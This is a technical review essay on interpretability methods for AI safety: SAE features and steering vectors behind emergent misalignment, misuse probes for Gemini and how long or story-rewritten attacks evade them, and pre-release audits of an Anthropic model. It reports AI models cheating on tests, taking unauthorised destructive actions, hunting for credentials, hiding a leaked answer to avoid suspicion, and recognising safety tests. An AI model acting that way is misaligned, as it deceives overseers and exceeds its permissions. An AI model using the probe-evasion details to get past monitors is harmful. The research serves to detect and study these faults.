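In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice stayed aligned. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers.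 A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training drew on a representation the model already had.

To look for it, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and computed each feature's change in average strength, $\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\text{after}} - \bar z_i^{\text{before}}$.
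2. They kept the 1,000 features that had strengthened most, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features while another model graded its answers, then retested the 40 most effective features at a range of strengths.
4. They read the texts on which the best features were most active.

This left ten features. The most effective one, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that have the model adopt a persona. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

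The search still used labels, although nobody had asked for a persona or for sarcasm. The questions were known to bring out misalignment, and Wang and colleagues used the grading model's scores to pick ten features out of 1,000. They therefore repeated the first step using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the original ten fell outside the top 1,000. Someone reading down the list could have found the main features, but would have had no way to test which ones mattered without the grading step.

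The SAE also helped to explain why training strengthens the persona. When Wang and colleagues added the feature to the original model, the wrong answers in all the bad-advice datasets became more probable, and most of the correct ones became less probable. Training can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a persona learned in pretraining, which also brings out the persona's other behaviours.

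### The persona feature as a warning sign

The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using nine of the misaligned models. Models not used in the ranking are a better test. In those models, the feature strengthened substantially with as little as 5% wrong answers in the training data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of wrong answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

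This could be an early warning or a false alarm, depending on what the evaluation misses. It was a useful warning for a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature was stronger in it than in a version trained not to cheat. Other tests showed that the cheating model was also more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

Some models fine-tuned on human-written answers, including harmless ones, began to give slightly incoherent and sometimes malicious replies, even though the toxic persona feature showed little activity. Wang and colleagues think these replies have a different cause.

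Even where the feature was active, it explained only part of the behaviour. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did. Each bad dataset produced its own mixture of faults, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy case because they already knew about the behaviour, a model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

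### One direction from labelled answers

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Soligo and colleagues, used labels instead of a dictionary. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Soligo's team subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned. Ablating it made many misaligned models more aligned, so the vector wasn't specific to the model it came from. The team also extracted separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

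A three-dimensional example shows the strengths of the difference of means and of SAEs. Suppose the first axis represents toxicity, the second sarcasm, and the third something the SAE never learned. If misaligned answers differ from aligned ones by $(3, 2, 4)$ on average, the difference of means is that whole vector. It steers well and includes the unknown part, but its only label is "misaligned", the category the researcher used to sort the answers. An SAE identifies toxicity at 3 and sarcasm at 2, and leaves the 4 in its reconstruction error.

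Wang and colleagues' SAE comparison linked misalignment to sarcasm and persona jailbreaks, which a single vector can't separate. The difference of means showed how much one direction could do without an SAE, and it took far less compute, since the SAE was trained on 136 billion tokens. Researchers could also look for the texts that score highest on a difference of means, but those texts might reflect several properties at once.

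A direction taken from a misaligned model might describe the result of training rather than the cause of that result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to rule this out by extracting a persona subspace, a small set of directions, before any misaligned model exists. It compares this subspace with random ones of the same size. The SAE's directions are related evidence because they also predate the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on pretraining text and the base model's activations.

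### Features that weakened

The original comparison tested only features that had strengthened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used an SAE of the same kind to test the 1,000 features that had weakened most. The feature that weakened most is most active on the text that marks the start of an assistant's message. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model.

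Many of the features that best restored alignment had only a limited effect when subtracted from the original model. They seem to protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona causes it. So the first explanation had left out an important part of the mechanism, even though its features passed causal tests. This fits the finding in *The Assistant Axis* that models became easier to push into other characters as they moved away from the ordinary assistant.

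### Large changes and actual causes

Ranking features by how much they changed also brings in many irrelevant ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers hand-sorted the features that had changed most and found that the majority concerned conversation structure, prompt structure or particular tokens. But the same meaningful groups appeared in every model. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had strengthened, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had weakened.

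Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank features by their estimated effect on the output. They need only one model, from which they sample a misaligned and an aligned reply to the same prompt. For feature $i$ at prompt token $t$, its attribution to a reply is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

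where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the activation and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ gives the rate at which the reply's loss changes as the activation moves. A feature scores high only if it is more active than usual and strengthening it would make the reply more probable. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the score for the aligned reply from the score for the misaligned one.

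For example, suppose a formatting feature is 4 above its average, and the gradient along its direction is −0.1 for both replies. Its attribution is 0.4 for each, so the difference is 0. Suppose a feature for provocative language is 1 above its average, with gradients of −0.5 for the misaligned reply and 0.2 for the aligned one. Its attributions are 0.5 and −0.2, a difference of 0.7, so it ranks higher despite being less active. A difference of means over the prompt's tokens would be zero, because both replies follow the same prompt.

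The formula estimates how the loss would change if $a_t \cdot d_i$ moved back to its average, assuming the loss changes linearly. The estimate can be badly wrong where the loss levels off, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing checked the top 100 features by steering. More of these features changed the behaviour than did the top 100 chosen by change in activation, and their average effect was larger.

One study examined two models, one misaligned after training on wrong health information and one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature, associated with provocative writing, ranked first for both. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, the largest effects of any feature tested. Someone with a supervised vector for each behaviour could have noticed that the two vectors overlapped, but would have had little reason to suspect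 that provocative writing was involved.

This method also needs labels: 35 pairs of graded replies for the first behaviour and 148 for the second. The labels describe the behaviour to be explained but not its cause. In practice, that may be a more useful sense of "unsupervised" than using no labels.

### Reading a difference of means through an SAE

The two approaches can also be combined. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the models in which Chen and colleagues had extracted persona vectors. The researchers fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, then took the fine-tuned model's average activation just before the reply and subtracted the original model's. This difference of means compares two models, so nobody has to label any replies.

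To interpret the difference vector, they ranked 131,072 SAE features by the cosine between each feature's direction and that vector. From the top 200 in one layer, they chose ten that seemed relevant, using steering tests, descriptions written by Claude and their own reading. The ten chosen for Llama included features for "uncensored" chatbot personas, psychological manipulation and fraud. Ablating the ten features in that layer significantly reduced misalignment in both models but didn't eliminate it, and the models' text stayed coherent.

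The cosines suggest that the listed features account for only a small part of the difference. For Llama, they range from 0.134 down to 0.079. A squared cosine is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along a direction, so the closest feature accounts for about 1.8% of the difference. All ten would account for about 11% if they were at right angles to one another. The rest of the difference could be irrelevant to misalignment, since any fine-tuning changes many things.

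With a dictionary this large, a feature can also make the list by chance. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so 0.134 is far above chance. But if directions were spread evenly, the highest cosine among 131,072 random ones would be about 0.07, close to the tenth feature's 0.079. A place on the list is therefore weak evidence without the steering and ablation tests. To the researchers' surprise, the ten features also strengthened considerably in a version of Llama trained on good data, though less than in the misaligned one.

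### Features inside a task vector

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used SAEs to decompose task vectors into features. Passing a task vector directly through an SAE worked poorly. A task vector averages activations from many prompts, so it is unlike the single activations that the SAE learned to reconstruct. In Gemma 1 2B, this activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstructed vector was noticeably less effective.

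Their solution, task vector cleaning, starts from the SAE's feature strengths $\theta$ and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term is the model's loss on the correct answers when the rebuilt vector steers it on prompts without examples. The second term penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes unhelpful ones to zero. Across several models and SAEs, cleaning removed 50% to 80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect.

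Among the remaining features were some that fire just before the model carries out a task. In ordinary text, the one for antonyms fires on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" has appeared. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these execution features. They then searched for features that influence the answer through other features, and found a second kind, detection features, which fire once an example of the task is complete. The two kinds are active in different parts of a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →":

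| Kind of feature | Activity on arrows | Activity on example answers |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 89.8% | 6.5% |
| Detection | 0.0% | 96.8% |

Ablating the detection features substantially weakened the matching execution features. The effect was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for putting a verb into its "-ing" form.

This partly explains how a model builds a task vector, which Hendel and colleagues had left open. Detection features respond to the relation at the example answers, and attention heads and perceptrons use that information to activate the execution features at the arrow. This is consistent with Todd and colleagues' finding that function-vector heads attend mainly to example answers. SAEs didn't find the mechanism alone, because researchers also chose the tasks, used the original vectors to decide where to look, and used the correct answers in cleaning.

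Kharlapenko and colleagues also measured how complete their account was. For a set of features $C$, they define

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(C)$ is performance with only those features left in place, $m(\emptyset)$ is performance with none of them and $m(M)$ is the full model's performance. If these were 0.58, 0.1 and 0.9, faithfulness would be 0.6. It took about 500 nodes to reach that value on average, where a node is one feature on one kind of token, such as arrows. The search also covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18. The diagram from detection to execution is therefore a good summary of one important path, but much of the computation lies outside it.

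### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. The tests in which SAEs did worse, including those by Kantamneni and colleagues and *AxBench*, all supply the concept in advance. By "unknown", Peng and colleagues mean only that the researcher can't say which concept answers the question, so the concept itself may be a familiar one such as sarcasm.

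Their main evidence comes from an earlier project by Movva and colleagues, who wanted to know which headlines attract readers. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Their other main example is Anthropic's work on how a language model plans a rhyme before writing the line.

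Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. If a feature leads someone to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label which headlines are about protests and test the idea without using the feature again. The feature can still be useful if it missed half of those headlines, whereas in detection every headline it misses is an error in the final result.

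The distinction is a useful guide, but SAEs are not the only tool for discovery. *The Assistant Axis* found its main direction with principal component analysis. Persona vectors pointed Chen and colleagues to romantic role-play and vague questions as unexpected causes of trait changes. Both groups had named something in advance, but so had Movva and colleagues, who used measured engagement to guide their search.

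The evidence also consists mostly of successes. Researchers can count a detector's mistakes on a benchmark, but when a dictionary lacks a concept, they see no sign that they missed it. The best test would be to give investigators models with hidden faults and compare their results with and without SAEs. According to Wang and colleagues, some teams in a 2025 auditing challenge used SAEs to find a fault they hadn't been told about and trace it to the training data.

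Peng and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. They also don't rule out that better SAEs will become competitive on those problems.

### How far to trust the dictionary

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the parts that the model uses. Jørgensen and Hansen warn that its list of features may not be complete, citing Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

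The number of causes in an explanation can depend on the SAE's dictionary. One SAE might contain the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and represent the activation $(3, 4)$ as a single feature with strength 5. Another might contain $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and represent it as two features with strengths 3 and 4. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but a researcher could interpret the first as a single persona and the second as two separate traits.

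Evidence from several models supports the findings on emergent misalignment. Separately trained SAEs for GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen all contained misalignment-related features for jailbreak personas or sarcasm. This is better evidence for the broad categories than for any claim about how many features are involved. However, about 0.5% of the training data for the Llama and Qwen SAEs was misaligned text, which may have helped them learn the features that the researchers wanted to find.

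Descriptions of features can also be unreliable. GPT-5 summarised the texts that most activated the provocative feature as long-form political argument and emotionally charged commentary. But the words most aligned with the feature's direction, such as "outrage", "revolt" and "evil", suggested something more extreme, and steering with it produced aggressive and often violent rhetoric. In Llama, an "opposite" feature activated both on jailbreaks asking for an "AntiGPT" and on ordinary discussions of antonyms, so a label based on only one of these groups of texts would be misleading.

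A search over SAE features alone will miss any cause that lies in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. In the DeepMind tests, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction made harmful intent harder to detect on new prompts, so the error contained useful information. Ablating features doesn't remove a cause in the error either if the researcher adds the error back, as Jørgensen and Hansen do when they steer. Finding no suspicious feature is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault.

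Random baselines are especially important when a search tests many features. If 1% of irrelevant features increased misalignment at a given strength, a search of 1,000 irrelevant features would find about ten that did. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore compared their results with the typical effects of random features, and many of their top features had larger effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* treats random controls of matching size as mandatory, because in superposition an intervention on one set of directions can disturb others that overlap with it. The same concern applies to supervised vectors, although a researcher who computes one vector is less likely to be misled by luck than one who picks the best of a thousand.

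## Probes and vectors in deployed and pre-release models

A monitor in a deployed product has to work on text that its developers didn't write and use little enough compute to run on every request. Probes add little compute because they read activations the model already produces. Google has used them to detect misuse of Gemini, and the Japanese company Rakuten has used them to find personal data in messages. Anthropic has applied emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAEs to a model before release. In all three cases the evidence comes from the organisations involved, and outsiders can check little of it.

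### Misuse probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while the model processes a prompt. The results informed the misuse probes that Google has since added to user-facing versions of Gemini.

Very long prompts were a particular problem. The simplest probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens:

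$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, and the tokens of a harmful request score 5 while ordinary tokens score −1. A 20-token harmful request scores 5 by itself, but if the user adds 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to almost −1. In the Gemini tests, this kind of probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Training on long prompts helped, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The researchers therefore looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

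An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, only partly solves the problem because the weights must add up to 1. If a harmful token gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 20 harmful tokens get 98% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 6% in a prompt of 900,000.

The researchers' MultiMax probe takes a maximum instead of an average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

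Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small neural network has transformed it, and each of the $H$ heads has its own direction $v_h$. Adding harmless text can't lower a maximum, but each extra token could raise it above the threshold and set off a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would set off a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

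As a compromise, they chose a design for further tests that computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. A run of suspicious tokens therefore usually counts for more than a single odd one. Alex McKenzie and colleagues had introduced the unweighted version in 2025 to detect high-stakes conversations. The newer Gemini probes include a small neural network, so they are not linear, and none corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream.

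These are some of the error rates. The weighted error in the last column counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | Missed known jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
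| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 2.21% |

The window probe performs nearly as well as the two larger Gemini models, Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than any probe in the researchers' results, although the researchers write that one variant of the window probe beat every language model they tested. The differences are small and the error bars are wide. An automated search, which used a language model to rewrite programs, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at probes that take a maximum.

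Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Experts and language models created the attacks in these tests, so the error rates don't measure how well the deployed probes work against real attackers.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

The researchers combined a probe with Flash, a larger model, by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. They accepted prompts that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one, and sent the rest to Flash. When the probe passed 8% of cases to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone, although the confidence intervals overlapped. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt.

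Combining two classifiers can beat using either alone only if they make different mistakes. The window probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash, while Flash missed fewer attacks spread over several turns. The thresholds also have to send the right cases to Flash, because an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless is never passed on.

### Personal data in messages to Rakuten's agents

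Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes found this data more reliably than other probes did, and that Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. This result contradicts most independent comparisons, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it because it sells interpretability methods.

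To protect users' privacy, the team trained the probes only on synthetic messages, in English and Japanese, then tested them on real ones. The probes classified every token using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a "sidecar" model that runs alongside the agent, rather than from the model that answers the user. They therefore show what is in the text, but not why the agent behaves as it does.

On real messages, the SAE probes found more of the personal data (higher recall) than probes on the raw activations. Attention probes came closer, but they also lost more accuracy than the SAE probes when moved from synthetic to real data. Goodfire suggests several reasons why SAEs did better here than in earlier studies, including a larger distribution shift, a smaller dictionary (32,768 features), labels for single tokens instead of whole prompts, and the Japanese text. On English text alone, the SAE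 probes did not beat the ordinary ones.

The main comparison used decision trees, which may also have helped the SAE probes. Decision trees split the data on one coordinate at a time. Like max-pooling, this suits SAE features better than raw activations. But this explanation is less likely because Goodfire also tried logistic regression and found that tree-based classifiers worked best for both kinds of probe.

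The strongest competitor to the SAE probes at detecting personal data was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama. It matched the probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when half of the tokens were enough. In favor of probes, Goodfire argues that a company can add new ones to the same sidecar model at almost no cost and without affecting the old ones. That would matter to a company with dozens of things to detect, not just personal data.

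Goodfire reports that both kinds of probe were 10 to 500 times cheaper than asking a large model, with similar accuracy. Probing Llama also worked far better than asking it. The SAE probe's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, was 96%, compared with 51% for Llama's own answers.

### SAE features as alarms during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains one of the most detailed accounts of these methods being used before a model's release. The company gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Most of the analyses used early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version misbehaves less.

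One project looked for trouble in transcripts from reinforcement learning:

1. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and used the pairs to find matching SAE features.
2. The researchers sampled training transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
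3. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
4. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept.
5. They reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

The dictionary came from unlabelled text, but the researchers chose most of the features used as alarms by comparing contrasting examples. They added others that they had noticed while reading transcripts.

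In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it found. In another, the model had to delete some files but had no deletion tool because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active as it planned this. The workaround succeeded, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions, a problem that someone checking only for task success would have missed.

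These cases show that the alarms can find real faults. They don't show how many faults the alarms miss or how many harmless transcripts they flag. Each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, so false alarms add up across many features, and the method depends heavily on how well later steps sort the flagged transcripts. Anthropic sometimes fixed faulty training tasks that the alarms had exposed, but it never used the features as a training signal, which could have taught the model to misbehave without activating them.

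### Emotion vectors

Researchers make an emotion vector much as they make a persona vector, but they use synthetic stories in which characters feel a given emotion, such as desperation. They record the model's activations on these stories and contrast them to obtain a direction. They then measure the model's activations along this direction either on the token just before a reply, where the measurement predicts the reply's emotional content, or throughout the reply.

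Anthropic warns that these vectors respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and mostly reflect the immediate context. It doesn't treat the vectors as evidence for or against subjective experience. It uses the term "functional emotions" for representations of emotion concepts that influence behaviour.

The researchers compared the vectors' readings with the emotions the model expressed when answering 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about the conversation ending. A language model scored the emotions in the answers. The correlation between these scores and the vectors' readings ranged from +0.18 for calm to +0.46 for valence (how positive or negative the emotion is). A linear prediction from the readings would therefore explain about 3% of the variance in the scores for calm and 21% for valence.

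The vectors can add information only where they disagree with the judge. In one reply, the model described "something that functions like resistance" and added that it wasn't exactly distress. The judge rated the reply low in negative emotion, but the readings for depression were two standard deviations above average. The vector might have detected something the reply understated, or it might have responded to the subject, since it was built from text about emotions. Anthropic found that most disagreements of this kind occurred when the model described an emotion without expressing it, which fits the second explanation.

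### Calm and destructive actions

Early versions of the model, working as a coding agent inside Anthropic, sometimes took destructive actions nobody had authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut off transcripts of these sessions just before the destructive step and had the model continue each one many times, with and without steering.

| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
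|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer |
| Rigour-related personas (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer |

Activations without steering showed the same pattern. Positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think, and the other two groups were less active. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act and negative ones make it stop and consider the risks. Making the model calmer in order to make it safer would have made this problem worse.

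The steering results are stronger evidence of a causal effect than the readings alone, but they have limits. The researchers tested many vectors and singled out the groups with reliable effects. They also plotted each vector's effect as the difference between the results of adding and subtracting it, which doesn't show the effect of either change alone.

In one session, an SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active when the model, which lacked the credentials to sign a code change, began searching the computer's memory for them. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching because the model tried ordinary methods instead. Adding enough of it also reduced the searching, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. If so, the disapproval would take over at high strengths, and testing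 a single strength could mislead researchers about what such a feature does.

The tools were less useful for explaining how training had changed the model. Cheating on tasks and acting without permission became more common between the pretrained model and the final one, but the researchers couldn't trace this to particular representations. The effect of a feature often changed during training, so an increase in its activity didn't always mean the same thing. The researchers had more success with a simple text search of the training data, which sometimes found examples where very similar behaviour had been rewarded.

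### Desperation and failed tasks

Other results seem to point the other way. The researchers gave the model an inequality that couldn't be proved. The reading on the desperation vector rose as the model's attempts failed, then dropped when it switched to setting the free variables to zero and proving only that trivial case. The reading spiked again when the model expressed doubt that this would work. Readings on the hope and satisfaction vectors rose as it presented its final proof, which was wrong. In another case, a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row, and the desperation reading climbed as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds.

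Anthropic concludes that some bad behaviour may result from representations of negative emotion. These trajectories alone can't establish that, since repeated failure could cause both the vector readings and the cheating. A reader could also notice the problem in these transcripts without the vectors, because the model had written "I'm stuck" and "This is getting desperate".

### Emotions or situations?

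Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests a different reading of the results, in which the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about emotions would pick up part of this representation. The vector could predict and even change the model's behaviour without being what normally causes it.

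Suppose a model uses three coordinates that represent lack of options, confidence in a plan and risk of being caught, and all the emotion vectors lie in the plane of the first two. A model that is running out of options might be at $(4, 0, 0)$. Its projection onto a desperation vector along $(1, 0, 0)$ would be 4, and steering along that vector would make the model act as if it had fewer options. A model that is hiding a mistake might be at $(0, 0, 5)$, where its projection onto every emotion vector is 0. In the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that developed the method, researchers extracted vectors for 171 emotions, but a set of any size can't detect anything at right angles to all its vectors.

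Peiris argues that this explains the results more simply. Paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, both made the model more careful, perhaps because they put it in a context that calls for caution. In the earlier study, steering Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation made it cheat more without sounding desperate, while steering it away from calm made it cheat more and sound agitated. Satisfaction rose during the failed proof, although the model had achieved nothing.

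Some of this weakens the emotional reading less than Peiris suggests. People are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, and a person can act out of desperation without showing it. The emotional reading also allows paranoia to prevent one kind of misbehaviour and desperation to encourage another. Peiris replies that allowing each emotion its own effects makes the hypothesis hard to falsify. That's reasonable, but an explanation that can assign a suitable "situation" to any result is also hard to falsify.

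The more useful part of the argument is Peiris's proposal to run the emotion vectors on two episodes in which early versions of the model concealed what they had done. Anthropic used SAE features to study these episodes but reported no emotion readings for them. In one, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. If the emotion readings stay flat while the SAE features are strongly active, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss this kind of concealment.

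Peiris also suggests the reverse check of running the SAE on the failed tasks to see whether features for cheating become active before desperation rises. A third test would only require computing the cosines between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. For the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the highest cosines with emotion vectors were about 0.13, for "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Each of these vectors therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length, although all 171 emotion vectors together could account for more.

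If the emotion vectors did not respond in those episodes, that would settle the practical question about monitoring there, but not what causes the model's behavior. The concealment features might be by-products of something else. If the emotion vectors did respond, they could still be tracking a situation that tends to accompany an emotion. Peiris accepts that identifying the right representation would require further interventions.

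### Describing activations in words

For the concealment episodes, Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a list of feature strengths. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

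$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. The autoencoders in the paper ended up explaining 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

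This loss does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Both models start as copies of the model under study and first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Training on these summaries keeps the descriptions readable but may also bias them. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not using a hidden code.

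Confabulation is a more serious risk. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Training doesn't eliminate such errors, perhaps because they can help the reconstructor. The wrong chronicle's name, for example, still identifies the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more reliable, so they read the descriptions for recurring themes. But they could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, because there are no known correct answers against which to check claims about what the model was thinking.

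The researchers tested some descriptions by intervening on the model. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in garbled lines.

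An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found some. Here the descriptions only had to suggest where to look, so their details didn't need to be accurate.

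### Signs that the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in use. To look for this awareness in Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe from the difference of means between prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that described the same situation without saying it was a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Based on the verbalizer's output, the model showed awareness in at least 7.6% of its turns in simulated safety tests, usually without mentioning it, compared with about 0.3% of turns in internal coding sessions.

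Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this kind of measurement on Opus 4.6. They used contrasting prompts to compute a direction for awareness of being tested. Steering the model toward this awareness made the descriptions mention tests more often, and steering away made them mention tests less often. Rewriting test questions to sound more realistic also tended to make the mentions less frequent. These results support using the measurement to compare conditions, but they don't show that any percentage is accurate. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model had openly expressed, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

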